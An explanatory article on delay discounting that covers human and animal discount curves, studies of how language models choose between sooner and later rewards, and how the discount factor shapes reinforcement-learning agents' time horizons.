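# Delay discounting applied to language models, AI agents and AI policy

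## How people and animals discount delayed rewards

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's present value as the delay before it arrives grows. For example, someone who would take $80 today over $100 in a year values the delayed $100 at no more than $80 today. Psychologists and economists study this through intertemporal choices, in which people or animals choose between outcomes that arrive at different times, usually a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. Pigeons, rats and monkeys tend to take a small, quick food reward even when waiting would get them more food overall, as Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?*, a theoretical paper that compares how several sciences treat waiting.

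People often confuse three features of discounting. Steepness is how much a given delay reduces a reward's value. Shape is whether each extra day removes the same proportion of the remaining value, or a smaller proportion as the delay lengthens. Consistency is whether a person who plans to wait still wants to wait when the time comes. Steepness does not determine consistency, so even a fairly patient person may go back on a plan every week. Much of the debate in this field is about how far the shape of a person's discount curve is evidence of their consistency.

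### Three discount curves

Economists have long used the exponential curve, which Paul Samuelson put forward in 1937:

V = A × e^(−kD)

V is the present value, A the amount, D the delay and k the discount rate. Houser (2025), in *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain*, gives the example of $10 due in five days, which is worth $9.51 today at k = 0.01 per day and $6.07 at k = 0.10. Every extra day takes off the same proportion. (The discount factor in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI agents by reward, is an exponential curve too.)

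Psychologists mostly prefer the hyperbolic curve:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here the proportional loss per day is k/(1 + kD), which starts at k and shrinks as the delay D grows. At k = 0.05 per day, value falls by 5% a day at first but by 1.25% a day at a delay of sixty days.

Suppose a person with k = 0.05 chooses between $50 now and $100 in 30 days, and then between the same two sums with an equal delay added to both.

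| Days added to both | $50, hyperbolic | $100, hyperbolic | $50, exponential | $100, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $40.00 | $50.00 | $22.30 |
| 10 | $33.30 | $33.30 | $30.30 | $13.50 |
| 60 | $12.50 | $18.20 | $2.50 | $1.10 |

With the hyperbolic curve, a person prefers the $50 when it is available immediately, but prefers the $100 when both rewards are two months further away. The preference switches when the $50 is ten days away. If the person keeps applying the same curve as time passes, always measuring delays from the current moment, they will plan to wait for the $100 but then want the $50 once it is less than ten days away. This change is called a preference reversal.

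Exponential discounting cannot produce a preference reversal between $50 and $100 paid 30 days later. The $100 is always worth 2 × e^(−30k) times as much as the $50, where k is the daily discount rate, because adding the same delay to both payments doesn't change the ratio. At k = 0.05 the ratio is 0.45, so the person always takes the $50. Below a k of about 0.023, they always take the $100.

The third curve is the quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, form. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) traces it to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and attributes its popularity among economists to David Laibson (1997). An immediate reward keeps its full value A, while a reward after delay D is worth β × δ^D × A, with β and δ between 0 and 1. Beta reduces the value of every delayed reward by the same proportion, however long the delay, so it directly measures present bias. Delta is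 ordinary exponential discounting. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.999 per day, the $100 in 30 days is worth about $48.50, less than $50 now. If both rewards are delayed by one more day, beta applies to both, and the $100 is worth almost twice as much as the $50.

The hyperbolic and beta-delta curves diverge at long delays. Under the hyperbola, the daily loss falls almost to nothing, while delta keeps compounding and can shrink even a huge outcome to very little. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who did much to establish the hyperbola, regards beta-delta as a compromise. In a review of behavioral economics, Ainslie (2015) argues that it accounts only for the reversals that emotional arousal causes, and that it accounts for those imperfectly.

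### How pigeons led to the hyperbola

Economists noticed the problem before anyone had a curve for it. Nineteenth-century writers attributed impatience to improvidence or a defect of will, according to Ainslie's *Specious Reward* (1975). In 1956, Robert Strotz observed that people often change their preferences as time passes, even though they have learned nothing new about their situation. He drew a bowed discount curve to account for this, but had no experiment that established the curve's form.

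Ainslie's 2015 review traces the experiments to Richard Herrnstein's work with pigeons. The birds pecked at two keys that each delivered grain at unpredictable intervals, and in 1961 Herrnstein reported that they divided their pecks between the keys in the same ratio as the grain deliveries. Under this matching law, a key that delivers grain twice as often as the other gets twice as many pecks. The birds also matched their pecks to the amount of grain when that varied. In 1967 Chung and Herrnstein added a delay between the peck and the grain, and the birds pecked in inverse proportion to the delay.

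Ainslie applied this to a single reward. If preference rises with amount and falls in inverse proportion to delay, a reward's value should be proportional to A/D, where A is the amount and D is the delay. But this would make an immediate reward infinitely valuable. James Mazur's 1987 version, A/(1 + kD), avoids the problem because a reward with no delay is worth exactly A. It also adds a parameter, k, for how quickly a reward loses value for a particular animal as the delay grows.

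Mazur tested the formula with a procedure in which pigeons' choices adjusted the delay. A bird chooses between a small amount of food after a fixed delay and a larger amount after an adjustable one. The apparatus lengthens the adjustable delay when the bird keeps picking the larger amount and shortens it when the bird keeps picking the smaller. Eventually the bird picks each about equally often. The delay at which this happens is called the indifference point, and there the two rewards have the same value to the bird. The experimenter can find this point without assuming any formula.

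Repeating the procedure with different fixed delays gives a line, and the slope of the line separates the theories. Say the larger reward is r times the smaller. Setting the two hyperbolic values equal gives

adjustable delay = r × fixed delay + (r − 1)/k

whereas the exponential gives

adjustable delay = fixed delay + (ln r)/k

If one reward is three times as large as the other, each extra second of delay to the smaller reward should make an animal willing to wait three more seconds for the larger one under hyperbolic discounting, but only one more second under exponential discounting. *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats* tested this in both species by comparing one portion of food with two, one with three, and two with three. The extra time the animals would wait for each added second depended on the ratio of the amounts, as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

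Pigeons also reverse their preferences as rewards get closer. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six pigeons 40 to 45 choices a day between a smaller, sooner food reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delay before the food. Every trial lasted sixty seconds, so choosing the sooner reward did not make the next trial start earlier. The pigeons chose the smaller reward when it was close and the larger one when both were further off.

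### A number for human patience

Nobody can put a person through thousands of trials with grain, so researchers usually estimate k from a short list of choices about money. The most common list is the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. One item offers $55 today or $75 in 61 days. The scoring method, which CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)* sets out for users of a clinical testing package, asks what k would make a person indifferent:

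k = (75 − 55) / (55 × 61) ≈ 0.006 per day

Someone who waits for the $75 must have a k below 0.006, and someone who takes the $55 must have one above it. Each item has its own break-even k. If the answers are consistent, the person switches from taking the money now to waiting as the break-even k rises, and the score is the geometric mean of the two break-even values on either side of the switch. If the answers are inconsistent, the scorer picks the k that fits the most choices.

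The reciprocal 1/k is the delay at which a reward loses half its value, which makes it easier to picture than k. For a k of 0.006, that delay is about 167 days. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors*, which used the questionnaire with college students, reports a possible range for k of 0.00016 to 0.25, which corresponds to delays of roughly seventeen years down to four days.

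Researchers working on language models have borrowed the questionnaire, but it measures only how steeply a person discounts. Its scoring assumes a hyperbola and every item has an immediate option, so a person who would go back on every plan they made can get the same k as one who never would.

Measured discount rates do seem to reflect real differences between people. In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) asked 56 heroin addicts and 60 controls of similar age to make choices between $11 to $80 immediately and $25 to $85 after a delay of one week to six months. Participants had a one-in-six chance of receiving one of the rewards they had chosen. The addicts' discount rates were on average twice those of the controls, and people with higher rates tended to score higher on impulsivity questionnaires. This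 comparison does not establish whether steep discounting leads to addiction or results from it.

A single k per person is also a simplification, because people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Psychologists call this the magnitude effect. In one set of hypothetical choices, the fitted rate was 0.022 for $50, 0.014 for $250 and 0.008 for $1,250. Stein and Madden (2021) report in *Choice bundling, unpacked* that experimenters have rarely found the effect in animals. A human discount rate is therefore of little use as a benchmark unless the sums used to measure it are also given.

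### Whether preferences reverse as time passes

Economic theory commonly assumes stationarity, meaning that a preference between two rewards a fixed time apart should not depend on how far off the pair is. *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (Kirby and Herrnstein, 1995) reports the best-known human test of preference reversal. Kirby and Herrnstein gave 36 people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one and varied the delays to both. As the delays shrank, 34 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one.

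That result does not show that people abandon their plans. Read and colleagues class the experiment as cross-sectional, meaning that it compares people's choices when the rewards are near with their choices when the rewards are far off, and does not follow one plan until the reward comes due. In another cross-sectional comparison they cite, 82% of people preferred the smaller of two sums four weeks apart when they could have it immediately, but only 37% did when it was 26 weeks away. People can have good reasons for such answers. A boy whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks may sensibly want $100 now over $110 in four weeks, without being in a hurry for money due in half a year.

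Read and colleagues asked people to choose twice between the same payments, once several weeks ahead and once when the smaller, sooner payment was about to arrive. If people discount hyperbolically, with delays measured from the moment of each choice, more of them should switch to the smaller payment than away from it. Switches in the two directions were equally common. Earlier studies of this type had mixed results. 23 patients in a substance-abuse program mostly shifted toward the sooner payment, while a group of MBA students mostly shifted away from it.

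Experiments with food give different results from those with money. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, people choosing a snack a week ahead often picked fruit, then took chocolate or nuts when the snack was in front of them. Money may be a poor temptation because nobody consumes a gift certificate the moment it arrives. But the snack result does not establish hyperbolic discounting either, because that interpretation assumes that the benefits of junk food come early and those of fruit come late.

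The discount rate k may also not predict where reversals happen. *In search of the preference reversal zone* (Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill, 2022) estimated 107 participants' individual discount rates for £820 and £1,000, then asked each person questions at delays where their own curve implied a switch. It found little evidence that either the hyperbolic or the exponential model could locate the switch in advance. The hyperbolic model predicted somewhat better, though the exponential model generally fitted the choices better.

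They also point to a gap in the usual argument for hyperbolic discounting. Exponential curves can cross too, if small sums have a higher discount rate than large ones. For example, if $50 is discounted at a rate of 0.04 per day and $100 at 0.025, then $50 now is worth more than $100 in 30 days ($50 against $47.20). When 60 days are added to both delays, the $100 is worth more ($10.50 against $4.50). This difference in rates, called the magnitude effect, can by itself produce the preference reversals that textbooks attribute to hyperbolic discounting.

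Attempts at commitment, the deliberate removal of one's own later options, are better evidence of inconsistency. In an experiment that Ainslie published in 1974, ten pigeons could peck a key for a small, immediate reward or wait for a larger one. Most pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a second key, available earlier, whose only effect was to stop the first key from becoming available. Three of the ten pigeons learned to peck the second key consistently, and they left it alone when it no longer blocked the first.

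Three birds is a small sample, but the logic is strong. An animal has a reason to use the extra key only if its preference is going to change. A consistent discounter, however impatient, expects to want the same thing later, so it gains nothing by deleting an option. People sometimes buy devices that restrict their later choices, such as savings accounts that make early withdrawal costly, but Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, cites experimental evidence that demand for them is quite limited.

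Ainslie explains the shortage by arguing that people have an easier method, which is to treat today's choice as a precedent for a whole series of choices. Stein and Madden give an example with k = 0.003 per day, where $1,000 in a year is worth about $477 today, so a person would take $500 now instead. But if the person decides three such choices together, each a year apart, the three larger payments are worth $1,024 today and the three smaller ones $895, so waiting becomes the better option. Under exponential discounting, bundling would not change the preference, because the ratio between the two discounted values is the same in every pair. Stein and Madden also tested bundles of one, three and nine payments on 252 adults, holding the total amounts constant, and found that bundling made people more willing to wait, most of all with nine payments.

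### Whether a hyperbola shows irrationality

Reasonable uncertainty can produce an exactly hyperbolic discount curve, so the curve alone doesn't show a defect in how people weigh the future, although writers on self-control often treat it as one.

Houser sets out the argument, which is due to Peter Sozou. Imagine a person with no impatience at all who worries only that a promised reward may disappear before it arrives. If the risk of loss is a known, constant λ per day, the chance that the reward survives a delay D is e^(−λD), and its expected value is A × e^(−λD). That is exponential discounting. Now suppose the person does not know λ. They think low risks likelier than high ones, and their beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of survival is then the average over all the possible risks:

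∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λD) dλ = 1/(1 + kD)

The expected value is A/(1 + kD), the hyperbola, because of a selection effect. A high-risk reward will probably vanish early, so one that lasts sixty days probably had a low risk all along, and a sixty-first day adds little danger.

This person would not go back on a plan, as the earlier example shows. At k = 0.05, they prefer $100 in 90 days to $50 in 60. If both promises still stand after 60 days, Bayes' rule lowers their estimate of the risk from 0.05 to 0.05/(1 + 0.05 × 60), or 0.0125. The $100, now 30 days away, is then worth about $73 to them, so they turn down the $50 and wait. Halevy proves the general result that a Bayesian who doubts whether rewards will arrive can show falling impatience in choices made at one time and still carry out every plan. The hazard argument therefore explains the shape of the curve and cross-sectional results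 like Kirby and Herrnstein's, but it does not explain why the pigeons blocked their own temptation.

Tannira and Bettencourt develop this into a more general theory. Their rule is to wait while the reward's proportional growth rate exceeds the discount rate and to act when the two are equal. They assume that beliefs about the hazard follow a gamma distribution with shape parameter n, which gives the discount curve (1 + kD/n)^(−n). When n = 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola. As n grows, which means the person is more certain of the risk, the curve approaches an exponential.

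An agent can switch from waiting to taking a reward even if its discount rate stays constant. If a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount each day, its percentage growth falls over time. An agent with a constant discount rate of 5% a day should therefore wait until day 20, when growth has slowed to 5%, and then collect. Slower growth in the reward has the same effect on choice as faster discounting, so an experimenter who measures only the discount parameter k is partly measuring what people expect to happen to the reward.

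The hazard of death is too small to explain steep discounting. Life tables put mortality at age 65 at roughly 0.01 to 0.016 per year, while a k of 0.006 per day is more than 2 per year, well over a hundred times higher. Tannira and Bettencourt accept that mortality falls one to two orders of magnitude short, and they consider forgone opportunities, risk aversion toward volatile rewards, and the pressure on people who live close to subsistence. Distrust of the person promising the reward is another possible cause, and perhaps the most plausible one in a laboratory. Their paper shows that such causes could make steep discounting rational, but it does not measure how much of anyone's actual k they explain.

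Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, question an assumption shared by the exponential and hyperbolic models, that people know what their future rewards will be worth to them. In a complicated and changing world, people have to imagine that worth, which takes effort. In their model, a person discounts at a constant, rational rate as far as they have managed to think ahead and gives no weight to anything beyond that horizon. A worker considering a pension contribution, for example, thinks about the smaller pay packet but not as far ahead as retirement. Newall and Peacey cite a study in which people continued a story about a man thinking over his future. Heroin addicts looked ahead nine days on average, and matched controls looked ahead 4.7 years.

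To produce preference reversals, Newall and Peacey must also assume that distant stretches of time take less effort to imagine than near ones. The same effort then lets the worker imagine further ahead when the whole choice lies in the future, so the worker agrees to contribute out of next year's raise but is unwilling to contribute today. Newall and Peacey offer psychological reasons for this assumption but do not derive it, and it produces reversals in their model much as the falling discount rate does in the hyperbola.

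In practice, they differ from Ainslie over the remedy. A hyperbolic discounter should commit to a choice in advance, whereas someone with a short horizon can think further ahead and stay free to adapt if circumstances change. In experiments, people who vividly imagine their own future do tend to become more patient, and in one experiment they bought fewer calories in a food court. These results fit the limited-horizon model, but they would also fit a hyperbolic discounter whose k had fallen.

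## What language models choose between sooner and later rewards

In 2023 researchers began asking language models to choose between sooner and later rewards, partly to see whether the models could stand in for people in surveys. The models looked very impatient in the first studies but more patient than people in more recent ones. Much of the change seems to come from how researchers asked the questions and which people they compared the models with.

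### Impatient models, then patient ones

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages. Each model played a survey participant and chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number one to 36 months after that. The larger reward grew with the wait at interest rates from 5% to 200% a year, reaching 27,000 tokens at the highest rate and longest wait.

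GPT-3.5 took the later reward 22% of the time, and raising the interest rate made almost no difference. It responded to the size of the rewards when both came on the same date, so it apparently compared dates first and then amounts. No ordinary discount curve describes this, because on any such curve a large enough later reward is worth more than the sooner one.

GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but it took the later reward only 16% of the time. Its fitted discount rate was about 1.7 to 2.2 a year. At a rate of 2, a token due in a year is worth a third of a token today. The human studies Goli and Singh used for comparison all found rates below 1.

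In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered nine models a choice between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years. They looked for the smaller sum at which a model chose each option half the time. Six models failed a basic competence check, and four of those, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, sometimes preferred $0 now to money later. The three that passed (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) all discounted more steeply than people.

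Two years later, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. On the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire, newer models discounted delayed rewards less steeply than people did. Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, had a k of 0.0025 per day. The larger Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model all had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for the human controls in Kirby, Petry and Bickel's heroin study.

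This difference in discount rates is large enough to change decisions. For a model with k = 0.0016, $75 in 61 days is worth about $68 now, so the model turns down $55 today and waits. For a person with k = 0.013, the same $75 is worth about $42, so the person takes the $55.

Three models with the same score may have different preferences, because every respondent who switches between the same two break-even points gets the same score. A score of 0.0016 covers anything from about 0.001 to 0.0025, so the delayed $75 could be worth anywhere from $65 to $71 today to a model with that score.

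*EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making, also found that models were patient. In data running to January 2026, 16 models chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. Their choices implied interest rates from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest one-year offer was $120. GPT-4 in Goli and Singh's study would have required about $270, so a model that impatient would have refused every one-year offer. Most models accepted far less than the maximum, so the cap does not explain their patience.

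### Why the answer changed

The studies report their results in different units. To make them comparable, the table converts each result into the present value of $100 due in six months. That delay is within or close to the range that most of the studies tested.

| Who chose | Estimated discount rate | Value now of $100 in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Human controls on the questionnaire | 0.013 a day, hyperbolic | $30 |
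| GPT-4, answering directly | 1.7 to 2.2 a year | $56 to $61 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 1.2 to 1.5 a year | $64 to $67 |
| Qwen3, Gemini and Claude models on the questionnaire | 0.0016 to 0.0025 a day, hyperbolic | $69 to $77 |
| People in two Danish studies | 0.25 to 0.28 a year | $88 to $89 |
| 16 models choosing for a user | 3.8% to 12.4% a year | $94 to $98 |

The human benchmarks varied more than the models did. GPT-4 was less patient than the Danish participants Goli and Singh cite, but it would have seemed patient compared with the questionnaire's controls. Part of the difference between the human groups probably comes from the magnitude effect, in which people discount small rewards more steeply, since the controls chose among fairly small sums. A claim that a model is "more patient than humans" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which humans.

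The prompts differed too. Goli and Singh told GPT-4 to answer as a survey participant without explaining itself. When they asked it to think step by step, it took the later reward 34.5% of the time, up from 16%. *EconEvals* always asked for reasoning and asked what to choose for somebody else. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen3 models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, who presumably has less need for money right away. When they described a heroin user in treatment instead, k rose by a factor of about 1.6. That is close to the twofold difference between the human groups, but even the less patient Qwen3 model, with a k of 0.0041, stayed well below the human controls.

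A hyperbola may be the wrong curve for a model, in which case the fitted discount rate, k, depends on the delays tested. Suppose a model discounts exponentially at 5% a year. The matching hyperbola has a k of 0.05 a year at a delay of one year and about 0.21 at 50 years, so the model looks about four times as impatient at the longer delay. Ross and colleagues fitted hyperbolas to delays of up to 50 years, so some of the impatience they measured could come from using the wrong curve.

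Changes in the models themselves are the hardest part to isolate, because these studies gave the 2023 and 2026 models different tests. Newer models are not reliably more patient. Within *EconEvals*, Anthropic's models went from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, while Google's went from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

### Whether the answers are stable

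A second test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues casts doubt on their own finding of patience. They kept the immediate sum and the delay from each questionnaire item and searched for the later sum at which the model switched to waiting, going up to 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B's switching points gave a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076, both above the human 0.013. The median is about seven times the k of 0.0025 that the same model scored on the questionnaire when playing the same person. The search assumes that once the model chooses to wait, it will keep doing so as the later sum grows. If it instead goes back and forth, the same set of choices can produce both the questionnaire's k and the search's k, and neither describes a preference.

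Step-by-step reasoning did not fix this. It reduced the number of items on which Qwen3-4B had a switching point from 26 of 27 to ten, because the model kept producing the same sentence about immediate needs however large the later reward became. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Qwen3-8B's count rose from eight to twelve. When Qwen3-8B played the heroin user and reasoned first, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items, often on the grounds that waiting would help its recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately. Some of Qwen3-4B's answers gave reasons for taking the money today but ended with "later".

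Reasoning made GPT-4 more willing to wait for a reward and a small Qwen model less willing. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use a model to simulate patients or consumers, because a model can give sensible-sounding reasons for absurd choices.

Other studies found similar problems. Anyone who discounts the future should choose the later reward more often as its premium rises and less often as the delay lengthens. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not show this pattern, including several that reason before answering. Software will still fit a discount rate, k, to these models' choices, but the value means very little.

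*Artificial Finance* (2025) used the beta-delta model to compare seven language models with people in 53 countries. The models were toward the patient end on both beta and delta, but some estimates were odd. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4.0, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek) had a delta above 1, which means that a reward's value increased with delay. Gemini's median beta was 1.13, the reverse of present bias, because it gives all future rewards extra weight relative to immediate ones.

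Models were more consistent in *EconEvals*, where all but one of 16 scored at least 0.80 out of 1 for consistency. When the prompt stated the user's interest rate, the models tested chose in line with it at least 94% of the time. Changing the user's name made almost no difference. Large models can evidently answer such questions coherently when the task is clear, so the instability may be worst in small models and role-play prompts.

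### Rewards that cannot arrive in time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a simpler check in which 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline by which the choice had to pay off. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so choosing the larger sum is a mistake at any discount rate.

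Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the version the paper studies most closely, picked the impossible reward 47% of the time with a one-year deadline, 50% with two years and 53% with five. These rates are near 50% because the model nearly always took whichever option came first in the prompt. The original Qwen3-4B picked the impossible reward more often, at 55%, 82% and 92%. Most of the other small open models also chose correctly less than half the time. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time.

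The Claude models never or almost never picked the larger sum when the deadline was under ten years, and nearly always did when it was ten. The paper takes this jump as evidence that their success came from a crude rule, but correct reasoning would produce the same jump, because the larger sum arrives at ten years. The better evidence for a crude rule comes from deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both rewards would arrive in time. At those deadlines, the choices of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to depend on the order of the options, but Claude Opus 4.7's did not.

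Order also distorts the results when there is no deadline. Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year reward 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first, so its overall rate of 55% is not good evidence of a mild preference for waiting. Order had much less effect on Opus 4.7, which chose the ten-year reward 94% of the time overall, and on GPT-5.4, which chose it 88% of the time. These rates don't show extreme patience, because even the smallest ten-year reward gives a return of about 18% a year. These are the newest models in any of the studies here, but the results may not hold for models released later in 2026.

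Researchers traced Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's choice between sooner and later rewards mainly to layers 17 to 35 of its 36 layers. The part of layer 24 that moves information between words had a particularly strong effect, and changing the activity there can make the model more or less patient.

### Hyperbolic curves and reversals

None of this shows whether models reverse their preferences the way people do. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) approached that question by examining the shape of the discount curve. It found that hyperbolic curves fitted the choices of larger models better, and inferred that these models put considerable weight on the future.

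The inference needs another step, because the shape of a discount curve does not determine its steepness. A hyperbolic curve with a k of 0.05 per day makes $100 in a year worth about $5 now, while an exponential curve at 5% a year makes it worth about $95. The hyperbola flattens out and eventually overtakes the exponential, but with these numbers that takes more than 160 years. To show that a model cares about the future, researchers need to report its k as well as the kind of curve that fits its choices.

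The shape of discounting also varies more across models than the finding suggests. *EconEvals* calculated a separate interest rate for each delay. If a model discounts hyperbolically, its rate falls as the delay grows. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate fell from 24.8% a year at one month to 9.0% at five years. But only nine of the 16 models had their highest rate at one month, and o4-mini's rate rose from 3.1% to 4.7%.

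Another possible explanation for a discount rate that falls as the delay grows is that waiting for a payment is a small nuisance. If the nuisance costs $1 on a payment of about $100, however long the delay, it adds roughly 12 percentage points to the annual rate for a one-month delay but only 0.2 for a five-year delay. Gemini 3 Pro Preview once chose $100 now over $105 in a month, and its written reasons included the mental effort of keeping track of a future payment.

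Most of these tests could not have detected a reversal. The questionnaire, *EconEvals* and Ross and colleagues' experiment always include an option available now, so they measure how much a delay reduces a reward's value but not whether a model would choose differently if both rewards were further off. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe Qwen3-4B's refusal to wait as present bias, but every item included an immediate option, so steep discounting alone would produce the same choices.

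Goli and Singh's study has the opposite limitation, which was deliberate. They always set the sooner reward a month away to keep present bias out of the estimates. In the beta-delta model, beta then applies to both rewards and cancels out of the comparison. GPT-4's high discount rate is therefore evidence of impatience between two future dates, but not evidence for or against present bias.

Two studies do vary when the rewards arrive. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hyperbolic discounting. Each test consists of two nearly identical prompts about a manager's decision, which the model answers in separate conversations. For hyperbolic discounting, the prompts differ in how far off the rewards are. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. The researchers ran 1,000 such tests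 for each bias and found all 30 biases in at least some of the models. That summary doesn't specify how many models showed hyperbolic discounting or how strongly.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put a similar question to 12 older models. The distant choice was between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. This was one of six questions about preferences, most of them about risk. Across the six, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question, and Claude 3 Opus did so for four.

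Claude 3 Opus gave mostly rational answers to none of the six questions, and its only answers that were neither rational nor human-like came on two questions about risk and framing. On the discounting question, it must therefore have shown the human-like reversal about half the time or more. This is suggestive, but the two versions of the question resemble a standard textbook example and appeared in the same prompt, so the model may have been reproducing descriptions of human behavior from its training data.

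Both tests are also cross-sectional, like Kirby and Herrnstein's, so no model makes a plan and then faces the same choice again when the date arrives. To test whether a model keeps to its plan, researchers would need an agent that remembers the plan and can break it.

### Choices about money that nobody receives

A language model's k measures which answer the model tends to give when asked to choose between a sooner and a later reward. It can't measure how much the model wants money soon, because the model, unlike the participants in the heroin study, has no chance of real payment and nothing to buy.

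The model may give that answer because it saw the original experiments in training, which Ross and colleagues could not rule out. It may also be imitating the person in the prompt, or treating the question as one about finance. The finance explanation seems likely for many of the models in *EconEvals*, whose implied rates of around 4% to 7% look more like investment returns than human impatience.

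Whether a model has preferences matters less when it gives advice. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) words its questions as a user asking whether to take one sum now or another later. If a real user asks that, the answer is the behavior of interest, and a model that changes its recommendation when the options are listed in the opposite order is giving bad advice.

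For agents that act over many steps, hypothetical choices are weaker evidence. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model would act as it says it would. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) takes a more direct approach by studying waiting itself, and not only a stated preference between two sums. It builds on the Stanford marshmallow experiments, which studied how long children would hold out for a better treat, and uses survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event happens.

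## How an AI agent's time horizon is set

Researchers have to infer a language model's patience from its answers, but they can choose how much weight an agent's training gives to future rewards. In reinforcement learning, they usually do this by setting one number, the discount factor gamma. Some safety researchers would like to keep gamma low so that agents have less reason to plan far ahead. But a low gamma often makes an agent less capable, and it does not always make the agent short-sighted.

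### The discount factor gamma

A training algorithm multiplies each reward that is t steps away by gamma^t, adds up the discounted rewards, and adjusts the agent's behavior to increase the total. A step might be a move in a game or a turn in a conversation. If gamma is below 1, the weights on all the steps add up to 1/(1 − gamma), which is a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent looks.

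Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or wait 30 steps for 10 points.

| Gamma | Rough horizon | Present value of the 10 points | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0 | 1 point now |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.42 | 1 point now |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 7.4 | Wait for 10 points |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count, because the weights shrink gradually and a large enough reward can make up for its small weight. In this example the agent starts to wait when gamma reaches about 0.926, where the rough horizon is less than 14 steps.

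All three agents discount exponentially, so their preferences are consistent over time. If both rewards move further away by the same number of steps, the agent with gamma = 0.9 still prefers the 1 point and the agent with gamma = 0.99 still prefers the 10 points. The agent with gamma = 0 places no value on future rewards, so it makes no plan that it could later break.

A myopic agent weighs only immediate or very near consequences, so it differs from a present-biased person, who plans to wait for 10 points but takes 1 point when it becomes available. The myopic agent never planned to wait, so the commitment devices that can help the person would do nothing for it.

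### Agents with other discount curves

An agent that discounts hyperbolically can put off a valuable task forever. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, using a simple simulated world whose rules the agent knew. At each step the agent could collect 4 points or work toward 1,000 points, which took six consecutive steps and gave no points until the last. Over 200 steps, an agent that always worked toward the large reward earned 33,000 points, and one that always took the small reward earned 792.

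At one setting of the hyperbolic curve, the agent's plan at every step was to take the 4 points once more and then start on the six steps. Taking the 4 points put it back where it had started, so it made the same plan again. It finished with 792 points, and the researchers counted 200 actions that broke its plans. Agents with exponential curves broke no plans at any of the ten values of gamma tested.

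The paper shows that a hyperbolic agent can procrastinate, but it doesn't reliably show how steep the discount curve must be for this to happen, because it reports more patience at higher values of the discount parameter while its formula implies less.

Lamont and colleagues also tested a curve that makes an agent more patient as a run goes on. It weights each reward by t^(−1.01), where t counts steps from the start of the run rather than the present, so a six-step wait matters less as t grows. The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two, and finally always worked toward the large one. It never broke a plan, because the relative weight of any two steps stayed the same throughout the run. An agent's patience can therefore change without making its plans inconsistent.

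### Training and the trained agent

Gamma is a training setting, and it need not match what the designers want or how the trained agent behaves. Designers often choose it for practical reasons. In the experiments in *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard training algorithm failed when gamma rose above 0.99, while lower values produced increasingly short-sighted, lower-scoring behavior. The researchers wanted the highest total reward, so they had the system learn altered rewards that would help an agent planning over a short horizon still do well on the total. At gamma = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400.

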